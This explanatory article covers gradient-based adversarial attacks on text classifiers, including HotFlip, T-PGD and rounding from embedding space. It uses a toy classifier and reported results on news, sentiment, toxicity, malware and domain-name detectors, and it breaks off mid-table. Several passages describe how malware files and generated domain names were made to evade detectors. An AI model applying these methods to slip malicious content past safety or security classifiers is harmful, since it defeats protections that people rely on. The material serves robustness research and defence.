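# Gradient estimation for adversarial attacks on text classifiers with a discrete embedding layer

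## What the embedding layer blocks and what it leaves available

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as news topics, positive and negative sentiment, or toxic and harmless. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute with real numbers, so the first layer has to turn text into numbers. This embedding layer looks up each token, which can be a character, a word piece or a whole word, in a learned table called the embedding matrix and passes on the token's vector. People who test such classifiers want to know which small edits to a text would change its class. For images, they can answer the same question with little computation by taking the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels. The output of a text classifier has no derivative with respect to the tokens, because tokens are discrete, so gradient estimation methods try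 to get comparable information in other ways.

### Adversarial examples, attack scores and access

Changing a single character can change a text classifier's prediction. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto township, which a character-level classifier labels World with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P makes the classifier label the sentence Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. The altered sentence is an adversarial example, which *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) defines as an input that the model gets wrong although it is imperceptibly close to one that the model gets right.

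Closeness is harder to define for text than for images. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, require a good adversarial text to fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep its original label when judged by a human reader. Replacing "good" with "tolerable" changes only one word but can change the label a human reader would give, and Guo and colleagues point out that inserting "not" can negate a whole sentence. Gradient estimation helps only with fooling the classifier. The other three requirements limit which substitutions an attacker may use, where a substitution replaces the token at one position with another.

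A search for such substitutions needs a number to push upwards, because a bare right or wrong gives no hint of progress. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) frames the search as the maximisation of an objective that measures how adversarial a candidate is. The name for that objective here is the attack score. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the classifier's loss on the correct class. Another common choice is the margin, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one. The label changes when the margin passes zero, whereas with more than two classes no single value of the loss marks the change. (Guo and colleagues write the margin with the opposite sign and minimise it.)

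Which estimators an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the outputs, and each forward pass of the classifier on one text counts as one query. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training data, and defends this assumption as a test against a worst-case adversary. The architecture and weights are enough to compute gradients. Gray-box attackers have partial access, for instance to the architecture but not its parameters. NIST also divides black-box attacks by what a query returns. Score-based attacks receive confidences or logits (the raw class scores before normalisation), while decision-based attacks receive only the predicted label and so have no graded score to work with.

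### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Take a classifier that accepts texts of exactly two characters from the alphabet a, b, c. Its embeddings have one dimension: a has the value 0, b has 1 and c has 3. Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at the two positions. The attack score is

S = 2z₁ − z₁² + z₁z₂

and the label changes when S exceeds 3.

Suppose the text begins with b. The program first replaces b with its integer index, 1, under the numbering a = 0, b = 1, c = 2. The embedding layer then fetches the row of the embedding matrix with that index. That row is the vector (1), which becomes z₁, and the formula for S stands in for all the later layers. The software library PyTorch includes a ready-made embedding layer, which its *Embedding* page describes as "a simple lookup table" that takes integer indices and returns rows of a learnable matrix. Real classifiers work the same way with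 longer rows. The news classifier of Ebrahimi and colleagues uses 25 numbers per character, and MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and classifies it as malware or benign, uses 8 numbers per byte.

With nine possible texts, the whole behaviour of the small classifier fits in a table:

| First character | Second character a | Second character b | Second character c |
|---|---|---|---|
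| **a** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **c** | −3 | 0 | 6 |

The text under test is aa, which scores 0. No single substitution changes its label: ba scores 1, ab and ac score 0, and ca scores −3. Two substitutions are enough, since bc scores 4 and cc scores 6. If an attacker changes the first character and then the second, the route to cc, the highest-scoring text in the table, passes through ca, the worst single substitution. An attacker with a real classifier cannot list every score in a table, because a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of n positions give Vⁿ texts.

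### Why the index has no derivative and the vector has one

A derivative measures how much the output changes for a small change in the input. It therefore requires inputs near the current one and a meaningful distance between them. Token indices meet neither requirement, because the embedding table has no row 1.5 and the numbering is arbitrary.

In the small classifier, the sign of a "slope with respect to the index" depends on the arbitrary numbering. Under the numbering above, with a in the second position, raising the first index from 0 to 1 turns aa into ba and raises the score by 1. If c instead has index 1 and b has index 2, and the rows of the table are reordered to match, every text keeps its score, but raising the first index from 0 to 1 now turns aa into ca and lowers the score by 3.

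Work on malware detectors treats this problem most explicitly, because bytes look so much like numbers. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, call raw bytes "discrete and non-ordinal", and the survey *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) describes them as "categorical data that do not possess a defined metric". In MalConv, for example, ordinary bytes occupy the indices 0 to 255, and the index 256 marks padding after the end of the file. The padding marker comes right after byte 255 in the numbering, but it is not a slightly larger byte. By contrast, a pixel brightness of 101 is close to a brightness of 100. For this reason, the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) contrasts images, where both the distance to the original and the gradient are straightforward, with text, where neither is.

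Programming libraries enforce the restriction. PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) supports only floating-point and complex numbers, which rules out integer indices. The *FAQ* for Captum, a library for explaining the predictions of PyTorch models, says "we cannot take gradients with respect to indices" and advises users to work with the output of the embedding layer instead.

That output is the place where derivatives begin to exist. After the lookup, everything the classifier does is arithmetic on real numbers, differentiable apart from isolated kinks in some activation functions. In the small classifier,

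∂S/∂z₁ = 2 − 2z₁ + z₂  and  ∂S/∂z₂ = z₁.

At aa, where both embeddings are 0, the slopes are 2 and 0. Computing them takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which carries derivatives from the output back through the layers. Training already uses the backward pass, so this requires no special machinery. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) notes that a bare index carries little useful information about a word, so it gives each word a vector that backpropagation adjusts. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) also propagates error gradients back to the embedding vectors that make up the input. An attacker reads the gradient at those vectors without changing the weights.

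### The lookup as a matrix product

The same lookup has a second description, with a derivative one step closer to the text. Replace the index of a token by its one-hot vector x, a vector of length V with a 1 at the token's place and 0 elsewhere. Let E be the embedding matrix, with V rows of d numbers each. Then the looked-up vector is

z = xᵀE.

For the character b in the small classifier, x = (0, 1, 0) and E is the column (0, 1, 3), so the product is 0·0 + 1·1 + 0·3 = 1, as before. *Efficient Character-level Document Classification by Combining Convolution and Recurrent Layers* (2016) defines its embedding layer as this kind of product. Programs normally fetch the row directly, which gives the same result without spending time multiplying by zeros.

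The product is linear in E and also linear in x. *Pixel Embedding* (2024) uses the linearity in E: in matrix form, choosing a column of the table becomes a differentiable operation, so a network can learn the table by backpropagation. An attack uses the linearity in x. As *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) sets out, the linear layer accepts any vector of V real numbers, one-hot or not. Its derivative with respect to x therefore exists everywhere, and the entries of E supply it. Joining this to the later layers by the chain rule gives

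∂S/∂x = E · ∂S/∂z.

The slope along a token's one-hot coordinate is the dot product of that token's embedding with the slope at the looked-up vector. For aa, this gives 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (0, 2, 6) at the first position and 0 × (0, 1, 3) = (0, 0, 0) at the second.

Only a few points in this enlarged domain are texts. The three one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the corners of a triangle, and the rest of the triangle consists of mixtures, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Guo and colleagues use this relaxation to feed mixtures to a classifier, taking the weighted average of the embeddings, which agrees with the ordinary lookup at every corner. Half a and half c has the embedding 1.5, which belongs to no character. Two thirds a and one third c has the embedding 1, so the later layers produce the same output for this mixture as for b. Some different sets of weights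 must share an embedding whenever V − 1 exceeds d, as it does here, where three tokens are embedded in one dimension.

### What "non-differentiable" means

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* that MalConv is "not differentiable in an end-to-end manner" because its embedding layer is a lookup table. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) say much the same in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* about networks that detect domain names generated by malware. Both statements are correct about the function that takes symbols or indices as its input. However, the chain rule still gives gradients at the embeddings, which both teams go on to compute, and these gradients can give an attacker information about the text.

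The results leave little doubt that those gradients carry information. Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malware files, under 1% of the network's input. Random bytes hardly helped the files evade MalConv, but bytes chosen with the gradient let 60% of them evade it. Fleshman and colleagues ran a related attack on 1,000 malicious files, and 95.4% evaded the same architecture. For the remaining 4.6%, the output had rounded to exactly 1.0 at machine precision, which left no usable gradient. The researchers note that a persistent attacker could get around this by replacing the final sigmoid with a linear output before running the attack. Because the gradient vanishes at the last layer, changing how the attack treats the embeddings would not restore it.

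The embedding layer prevents an attacker from converting an altered vector directly back into text. A gradient step moves a token's vector to a new point, and the embedding table almost certainly holds no token at that point. Drichel and colleagues describe this problem for domain names and round each altered vector to a nearby character's embedding. Of the 32 attacks they tested, 30 use such rounding, and 19 of the 32 raised the miss rate of undefended classifiers to about 100%.

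The gradient still does not determine the step size, which affects which character rounding selects. If we start from aa and move z₁ along its slope of 2 with step size η, its new value is 2η. If η is below 0.25, the nearest character is still a, so the input does not change. Between 0.25 and 1, the nearest is b, which raises the score by 1. Above 1, it is c, which lowers the score by 3. In larger models, rounding can also garble the text. Xu and colleagues compared six attacks on sentiment classifiers at matched levels of success, and two that moved word embeddings along the gradient and then took the nearest words tended to produce word salad.

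The gap between vectors and texts also matters for defences, because resistance to vectors that no text can produce is a poor guide to resistance to altered texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one news classifier on noisy embeddings and another on real character substitutions. Their attack succeeded 87% of the time against the first, 69% against the second, and 98% against a classifier with neither defence.

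### Three quantities that share the name "gradient"

Papers on text attacks use "the gradient" to mean at least three things. These are used to answer different questions, and their values differ in the small classifier.

The gradient at the embedding, ∂S/∂z, has d components for each position. It gives the direction in which a small change to the looked-up vector would raise the attack score, and how fast the score would rise, but it does not identify a replacement token.

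The slope along the one-hot coordinates, ∂S/∂x, has V numbers for each position, one per token. Subtracting the current token's number from another token's gives the rate at which the score would rise as a little weight moved from the current token to the other. HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses this difference as a first-order estimate of the effect of a full substitution. The V numbers are computed from the d slopes at the embedding, so they contain no additional information about the later layers. In MalConv, 8 slopes at the embedding determine the slopes for all 256 possible bytes at that position, so the ranking of bytes depends only on how far each byte's embedding lies along a single direction.

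The gradient of the expected score belongs to a different function. Give each position a token distribution, that is, a probability for every token, and sample whole texts from it, choosing each position independently. The expected score is the average attack score of those texts. In the small classifier, with pᵢ for the probability of character i in first place and qⱼ for that of character j in second place, it is

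F(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ S(ij).

Its gradient tells how the average would respond if the distribution shifted some probability towards a given token.

An objective of this type is an average that is a polynomial in the probabilities, so it has a gradient everywhere. Only the sampling step has no derivative, though Guo and colleagues call the objective non-differentiable because its samples are discrete. The average is hard to compute because it sums one term for each of the Vⁿ texts. Guo and colleagues avoid this sum by using the Gumbel-softmax to sample smooth mixtures that stand in for discrete tokens.

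The relaxed score and the expected score agree on every actual text and part company in between. Take half a and half c in first place, followed by a. The relaxation averages the embeddings first and obtains S(1.5, 0) = 0.75. The expected score averages the scores of aa and ca and obtains −1.5. Since the two functions differ inside the triangle, their slopes can differ even at its corners:

| Quantity at the text aa, first position | Question it answers | Value |
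|---|---|---|
| Slope at the embedding | Which way should the vector move? | 2 |
| Slope along one-hot coordinates (a, b, c) | What does a little of this token's embedding add? | 0, 2, 6 |
| Gradient of the expected score (a, b, c), all probability on aa | What does a little more probability on this token add? | 0, 1, −3 |

The last row repeats the exact scores of aa, ba and ca. When all the probability is on one text, each entry of the expected-score gradient is the true score of that text with the entry's token substituted. The one-hot slopes would match these entries if S were linear in z₁, but S contains the term −z₁². For c, the predicted change is a rise of 6, but the true score falls by 3.

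Spreading the distribution changes the result again. If all three characters are equally likely at both positions, the expected-score gradient is (0, 2.33, 1) in first place and (−0.67, 0.67, 3.33) in second place. Each entry is the mean score of the texts that have that character in that position. The value for c in second place is large because bc and cc both score high. At aa, all three quantities are flat in second place, because S does not depend on z₂ when z₁ is 0. Which result is more useful depends on whether the attacker may change one character or several.

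### Bias and variance

An estimator's bias is the difference between its average result, over many repetitions, and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of single results from that average. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Taking more samples reduces the variance but not a bias built into the method.

Suppose an attacker wants the average score of texts that begin with b, with the second character uniformly random. The score of one randomly drawn text is 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. Its expected value is the true average, 7/3 (about 2.33), so the estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 14/9 (about 1.56). Averaging nine independent draws reduces the variance to a ninth of that, about 0.17, but requires nine queries.

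Suppose the attacker uses the one-hot slopes to estimate the effect of changing aa to ba. The estimate is 2 on every run and the true change is 1, so the bias is 1 and the variance is zero. The 2 is the exact slope of the relaxed score, and it is biased only as an estimate of the effect of a whole substitution.

A method can also combine sampling with a smooth approximation, and it then has both kinds of error. Guo and colleagues minimise their smooth objective using random samples, and warn that some texts drawn from the optimised distribution may still fail to fool the classifier. They therefore keep drawing texts and running the classifier on each until it misclassifies one or they reach a fixed limit.

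## Estimating substitutions from one backward pass

A single forward and backward pass gives an attacker a slope for every token at every position. The simplest attack, used by HotFlip, predicts the gain from each substitution using these slopes, makes the substitution with the largest predicted gain, and repeats. An older approach, adapted from attacks on images, moves the embedding vectors along the gradient and then looks for tokens that match the new vectors. Both approaches can fail because a gradient describes small changes, and the distance from one token's embedding to another's may not be small.

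### Scoring every substitution at once

Suppose that position i holds token a, with embedding e_a, and that the attacker is considering token b, with embedding e_b. As described earlier, Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the effect from the difference between the two tokens' one-hot slopes:

ΔS ≈ ∂S/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂S/∂xᵢ(a) = (e_b − e_a) · ∂S/∂zᵢ.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the current text and record the attack score.
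2. Run the backward pass to obtain the gradient at each position's embedding.
3. Multiply each gradient by the embedding matrix, which gives V slopes per position, and subtract the current token's slope from each of the others.
4. Discard any forbidden substitutions and make the one with the largest estimate.
5. Run the classifier on the new text. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to step 2.

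Step 3 takes very little time. For a 200-character input, 25 numbers per embedding and a 70-character alphabet, it needs 350,000 multiplications, far fewer than one pass through a typical network.

In the small classifier, the slopes at aa are 2 and 0, and the largest estimate is 6, for changing the first character to c. The attacker therefore moves to ca, where the true score is −3 and the slopes are −4 and 3.

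| Current text | New text | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | ba | 2 | 1 |
| aa | ca | 6 | −3 |
| aa | ab | 0 | 0 |
| aa | ac | 0 | 0 |
| ca | aa | 12 | 3 |
| ca | ba | 8 | 4 |
| ca | cb | 3 | 3 |
| ca | cc | 9 | 9 |

At ca, the largest estimate is 12, for going back to aa. An attacker who always follows the largest estimate will therefore alternate between aa and ca forever. Freezing each position once it has changed prevents this. The best remaining choice at ca is cc, which scores 6 and changes the label.

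An attacker who ran the classifier on every candidate would first choose ba and then bc, which scores 4 and also changes the label. With frozen positions, this exact search takes seven forward passes, including the one on aa. The gradient method takes three forward and two backward passes. It reaches a higher score, but only by luck, because the estimate for ca had the wrong sign and led the method to choose the worst text in the table as its first step.

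### Insertions and deletions

The same gradient can also score insertions and deletions if the classifier pads words to a fixed length, because each edit is then a series of substitutions. For example, suppose "cat" is stored in five slots, with padding symbols in the last two. Inserting an h after the c changes the second slot from a to h, the third from t to a, and the fourth from padding to t. Deleting the a changes the second slot from a to t and the third from t to padding. Ebrahimi and colleagues score each insertion or deletion by adding up the estimates for its substitutions.

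Each substitution changes two coordinates of the one-hot input by 1, so the change vector for a chain of N substitutions has length √(2N). The researchers divide the summed estimate by this length. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou later found in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that this normalisation made little difference.

The sum also leaves out interactions between positions. If we change aa to bc in one move, the estimates add up to 2 + 0 = 2, but the score rises by 4. At aa, the slope at the second position is 0, and it becomes positive only once z₁ has risen.

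Insertions and deletions take up to n times as long to score as substitutions, where n is the maximum number of characters in a word. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of the attack's edits were substitutions, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

### Beam search and its cost

An attacker can guard against a bad early choice by following several sequences of changes at once. A beam search of width b keeps the b most promising texts, computes a gradient at each, scores all their possible successors, and again keeps the best b. HotFlip ranks a sequence by the sum of the estimates for its changes, computing a new gradient after each change.

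Starting from aa with a beam of width 2, the search keeps ca, with an estimate of 6, and ba, with an estimate of 2. In the next step, the two highest totals are 6 + 12 = 18 for aa and 6 + 9 = 15 for cc. The search therefore finds cc without freezing any position. However, the totals are badly inflated, since aa is the starting text and its total should be 0 rather than 18.

In their translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by adding the latest estimate to the true loss reached so far. This requires no extra queries, because the search already runs the model on every text it keeps. In the example, ca now contributes its true score of −3, so cc gets −3 + 9 = 6, its exact score. But aa gets −3 + 12 = 9 and still ranks first, because the latest estimate is as wrong as before.

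For a beam of width b and r changes, HotFlip needs about br forward passes and br backward passes. An exact search has to try V tokens at L positions for each text in the beam, which takes about brLV queries. With b = 10, r = 5, L = 200 and V = 70, the numbers are

- 10 × 5 = 50 forward and 50 backward passes for HotFlip
- 10 × 5 × 200 × 70 = 700,000 queries for exact search.

If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, HotFlip uses the equivalent of 150 queries in total. Trying every combination of five changes would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ queries, according to the formula for brute-force search on a poster by Ebrahimi and colleagues. HotFlip's advantage over exact search grows with the vocabulary size V, because the number of gradient passes does not depend on V.

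### Results on news and sentiment classifiers

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a dataset of news items in four classes, with 120,000 training and 7,600 test texts. Their classifier, a CharCNN-LSTM, builds a vector for each word from its characters and then processes these vectors in order with a recurrent network. The attack used a beam of width 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. The researchers excluded changes that produced another word in the vocabulary, since these would be more likely to alter the meaning.

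When the attack had to reach at least 50% confidence in the wrong class, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text. When it had to reach 90% confidence, beam search still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts. Greedy search, which follows only one sequence, did less well, especially at high confidence. The changes had little effect on crowd workers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on unaltered texts and 85.71% on altered ones.

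For the comparison of training methods described earlier, the researchers used the full test set and set no confidence requirement. They also tested a classifier trained on random character changes.

| Added in training | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
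| HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip substitutions also gave the lowest error on unaltered texts. To save time, the researchers computed one gradient per training text and made all the top-ranked substitutions together, changing 20% of the characters. The test attack recomputed the gradient after each change and used beam search. The researchers give this stronger search as the main reason the attack still succeeded on 69% of the texts. The experiment predates the widespread use of transformer classifiers, so its percentages are mostly of historical interest.

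Word substitutions were much less successful once the researchers tried to preserve meaning. On a sentiment classifier for film reviews, they required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original's. They also ruled out replacing stop words, such as "the", or using another form of the same word. With one or two substitutions, they could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. One of them replaces "good" with "terrific" in an otherwise scathing review.

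Xu and colleagues measured a larger effect on short film reviews, where one HotFlip word substitution cut a classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. On restaurant reviews of up to 50 words, accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. These drops can overstate the attack's success, because accuracy also falls when a substitution changes the label a human reader would give.

### Why the estimate fails over a full substitution

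The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one embedding to the other. A Taylor expansion shows what this leaves out. If the first embedding changes by δ, then

S(z₁ + δ) = S(z₁) + S′δ + ½S″δ² + …

where S′ and S″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to z₁. HotFlip keeps only S′δ. In the small classifier S″ is −2, so the true change from aa is 2δ − δ². This gives 2 − 1 = 1 for b, where δ = 1, and 6 − 9 = −3 for c, where δ = 3. Any move beyond δ = 2 lowers the score, and c lies beyond that point. The change from ca back to aa has the same curvature error, and its estimated gain of 12 becomes a true gain of 12 − 9 = 3.

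For a smooth classifier whose curvature along the path never exceeds M in magnitude, the error is at most ½M‖δ‖². In a given direction, the estimated gain is proportional to the distance between the embeddings, while this bound grows with its square. An attacker who picks the largest estimate therefore tends to favour distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable. The attacker cannot take a smaller step, because the text must contain a whole token. Piecewise linear networks have no curvature between their kinks, but a substitution may cross many kinks and cause a similar error.

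Using the loss as the attack score adds curvature. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's. Suppose a substitution reduces m from 5 to −3. The slope of the loss at m = 5 is so small that the estimated rise is about 0.05, but the true rise is 3.04. If m changes linearly, the estimate still ranks the candidates correctly, because the loss always rises as m falls. Using the margin as the attack score avoids this error.

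### How well the estimate ranks substitutions

An attacker who only needs to choose a substitution can use inaccurate estimates of the change in loss, as long as they rank the substitutions correctly. The errors add little to the average number of substitutions needed. Ebrahimi and colleagues report in their poster that the gradient attack needs on average about one more character substitution than exact scoring and runs much faster.

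In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the top-ranked substitution in every word of each German test sentence, then compared the true rise in loss with the sum of the estimates. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical order, and the estimates varied less than the true values. However, each data point was a whole sentence, and long sentences may have larger totals on both measures, so the correlation does not measure how well the estimate ranks the alternatives at a single position.

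The gradient helped most when there were many options. With one character changed in every word, gradient-guided substitutions reduced translations from French to a BLEU score of 4.27, compared with 6.98 for random substitutions. (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so a lower score means more damage.) For deletions, where the only choice is which character to remove, the scores were closer, at 4.99 with the gradient and 5.86 at random. For swaps of neighbouring characters in German, random choices did slightly more damage than the gradient.

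*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used the same first-order estimate to rank token substitutions in a prompt that might raise the activation of features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B, then tested candidates individually. In samples from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, improvements were about as common at the lower ranks as at the higher ones, but the largest were concentrated near the top. In samples from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens yielded more improvements. The estimate also gave very low ranks to some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

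These results suggest that the estimate is better at narrowing down a large vocabulary than at picking the best token from a shortlist. Features in a language model may be harder to predict than a classifier's margin, since some respond to only a few specific tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes an attack that still uses the estimate to shortlist 50 tokens at each position, then evaluates those tokens directly.

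### Moving the vector and mapping it back

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used gradients before HotFlip to attack a film-review classifier whose dictionary had 10,000 words (*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2016). For each word they wanted to change, they computed the gradient of the output for the current class. They then chose the replacement for which the signs of the change in embedding best matched those needed to lower that output. Repeating this fooled the classifier on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The classifier had labelled every training review correctly beforehand, but its accuracy on test reviews was only 78.21%, so the result may not carry over to new texts.

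Matching signs ignores how far away the new word is. At aa in the small classifier, both b and c lie in the direction of the gradient, so they match its sign equally well, but substituting b raises the score and substituting c lowers it. Exact ties are less likely with the 128 numbers per word that Papernot and colleagues used, but their rule still ignores distance.

Other attacks move the vector and then round it to the nearest token. One of them uses the fast gradient sign method, designed for images, which changes every component of the input by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. *TextBugger* (2018) reports that this attack succeeded 25% to 41% of the time against sentiment classifiers, compared with at most 2.7% for changing random words. TextBugger's own attack succeeded 80% to 95% of the time. It uses the gradient to select important words, then tries misspellings,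 lookalike characters and similar words, and keeps the edit that most reduces the classifier's confidence. Because the two attacks make different kinds of edits, comparing them does not show how much rounding to the nearest token lowers the success rate.

Embedding noise that is useful in training can be hard to turn into text. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports that earlier training methods based on such noise almost never produced effective adversarial texts. The paper's method finds the word with the largest perturbation and replaces it with the word that best matches that perturbation. In one example, replacing "this" with "that" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

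Mapping back to characters can undo a successful attack. For example, one of the shortest moves from aa that takes the score past 3 leads to about z₁ = 1.3 and z₂ = 1.62, where the score is 3.02. The nearest character to each value is b, but the text bb scores only 2, so rounding moves the input back across the decision boundary.

Rounding after every small step causes a different problem. A step size below 0.25 leaves aa unchanged after rounding, so an attacker who restarts from the rounded text each time stays at aa. If the attacker keeps the unrounded vectors and uses rounding only to read off the current text, the steps add up. With a step size of 0.1, the text becomes ba after 4 steps, bb after 10 and bc after 21, when the score is 4 and the label changes. The small steps avoid the jump to ca because the slope in the first position falls as z₁ grows. This takes 21 gradients, while HotFlip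 with frozen positions needed two.

### T-PGD

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use accumulated steps in their T-PGD attack, described in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* They argue that choosing a word from a single gradient can require too large a step for the linear approximation to hold. T-PGD takes its gradients from the attacker's own copy of BERT, a transformer language model, fine-tuned for the same kind of task as the target classifier. It needs only the predicted label from the target classifier.

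Each T-PGD attempt starts by masking a random word and adding a little random noise to the embeddings. The altered embeddings then pass through several layers of the local BERT model. At a chosen layer, T-PGD decodes the result into tokens with a masked-language-model head, the part of BERT trained to fill in missing words. This decoder can use the surrounding context, whereas nearest-neighbour rounding treats each position separately.

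If the decoded text is new and more similar to the original than earlier candidates, T-PGD submits it to the target. If the attack has not succeeded, T-PGD takes another small gradient step from the altered embeddings rather than from the embeddings of the decoded text. It also limits how far the embeddings can move from the original and adds a term to the objective to keep the decoder accurate.

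On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, T-PGD fooled a BERT classifier on 97% of the texts. Replacing the gradient with random noise of similar size lowered the success rate to 47%. On three other target models, random noise succeeded on 50% to 57% of the texts, compared with 94% to 97% for T-PGD. The gradient therefore made a large difference, but masking, decoding and repeated queries fooled the classifiers about half the time without it.

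Some of the successful changes probably altered the sentiment for human readers too. Human judges assigned the correct label to 92% of the original sentences but only 68% of the T-PGD versions. Removing the term that keeps the decoder accurate raised the success rate against BERT to 100% but lowered a score for similarity to the original from 0.92 to 0.79. Yuan and colleagues did not compare T-PGD with HotFlip, so these results do not show whether small accumulated steps work better than full substitutions.

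### Rounding in attacks on domain-name classifiers

Drichel and colleagues measured how much the rounding method matters when an attacker wants a malware-generated domain name to pass as benign. The rounded text must also be a valid domain name, so it can contain only letters, digits and hyphens, cannot start or end with a hyphen, and cannot have padding in the middle.

They tried three ways to measure which character is nearest: straight-line distance, the largest difference in any component, and the angle between vectors. They also used two rules for choosing the name's length. The cutoff rule ends the name where the nearest symbol is padding, with a minimum of seven characters. The search rule tries every length from 7 to 63 and keeps the one with the highest loss.

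The choice of rounding rule made a large difference for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Before rounding, the embedding-space attacks made the classifiers miss 98% to 100% of malicious inputs. After rounding with the cutoff rule, the classifiers missed only 10% to 15% of the Carlini-Wagner inputs, because the average name had changed by less than one character. With the search rule, they missed 89% to nearly 100%. An evaluator who used only the cutoff rule with this attack could have mistaken an undefended classifier for a robust one.

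Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed distance of the original, was less affected. With a limit on Euclidean distance and the cutoff rule, its miss rate ranged from 62% to 90%, depending on the distance measure used to find the nearest character. HotFlip needs no rounding and raised the miss rate to 94.04% with one substitution and 99.48% with two.

An attacker could also evade these classifiers without a gradient. The adversarial names contained many hyphens, so Drichel and colleagues replaced about half the characters of each malicious name with hyphens at random, which raised the miss rate to 99.9%. The letter i was also common, partly because it was the character closest to padding in three of the five trained models, so rounding could fill unused positions with i's. Adding i's to the front of a name until it had 48 characters produced a miss rate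 of 96.0%. Some of the rounded attacks' success may therefore come from the extra length and the rounding rule rather than from accurate gradients.

A model that was robust to altered vectors was not necessarily robust to altered names. In the first of the five trained models, training on adversarial vectors reduced the miss rate for one version of projected gradient descent to 5% before rounding, but the same attack had a miss rate of 98% after rounding by angle and searching over lengths. Training on both vectors and names improved robustness to most of the rounded attacks, but HotFlip still had a miss rate of 96%.

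That 96% cannot be compared directly with HotFlip's success rate on news texts. Drichel and colleagues set no limit on how much an attacker could change a name, because ordinary users do not see these requests. With enough changes, an attacker can produce a name that looks just like a benign one, and even a good classifier should then accept it.

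## Improving the one-pass estimate by averaging and rechecking

HotFlip makes a mistake in the small classifier because it chooses ca based only on the gradient at aa. An attacker can catch bad estimates by running the classifier on the most promising substitutions before choosing one, which takes a few more queries. The attacker can also improve the estimate by averaging gradients measured at several points. The two methods work well together because a better ranking leaves fewer texts to recheck.

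### Rechecking a shortlist

The attacker ranks all permitted substitutions by their first-order estimates, as before, but treats the top K as a shortlist. They run the classifier on each of those K texts and keep the one with the highest true score, provided it beats the current text. Then they compute a new gradient and repeat. In the small classifier, with K = 2, the search goes as follows:

| Current text | Shortlisted text | Estimated change | True score | Result |
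|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa (score 0) | ca | 6 | −3 | rejected |
| aa (score 0) | ba | 2 | 1 | kept |
| ba (score 1) | bc | 3 | 4 | kept, and the label changes |
| ba (score 1) | bb | 1 | 2 | rejected |

At ba, the slopes are 0 in the first position and 1 in the second. The estimates for bb and bc are exact because S is linear in z₂.

This search takes five forward and two backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the search takes more compute than the seven queries of the exact search, so rechecking a shortlist isn't worthwhile for an alphabet of three. It does save compute at realistic sizes. For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, an exact search needs 200 × 69 = 13,800 queries per substitution, while a shortlist of 32 needs 33 forward passes and one backward pass.

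Rechecking removes false alarms from the shortlist but cannot recover a good substitution that the estimate left off, so the length of the shortlist matters. With K = 1, the attacker would check only ca, find it worse than aa and give up, although two substitutions are enough to change the label. An evaluator who saw only that outcome might record the classifier as robust on this text.

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how rechecking affects attacks on a character-level network that detects toxic comments, trained on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They compared HotFlip with a variant called HotFlip+, which uses gradients to discard unpromising substitutions and then runs the classifier on many of the rest. The times below are calculated from the paper's relative speeds and its one absolute figure, 12 milliseconds per substitution for its fastest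 method.

| Search | Substitutions per text, all texts | Substitutions per text, easier 85% | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 s |
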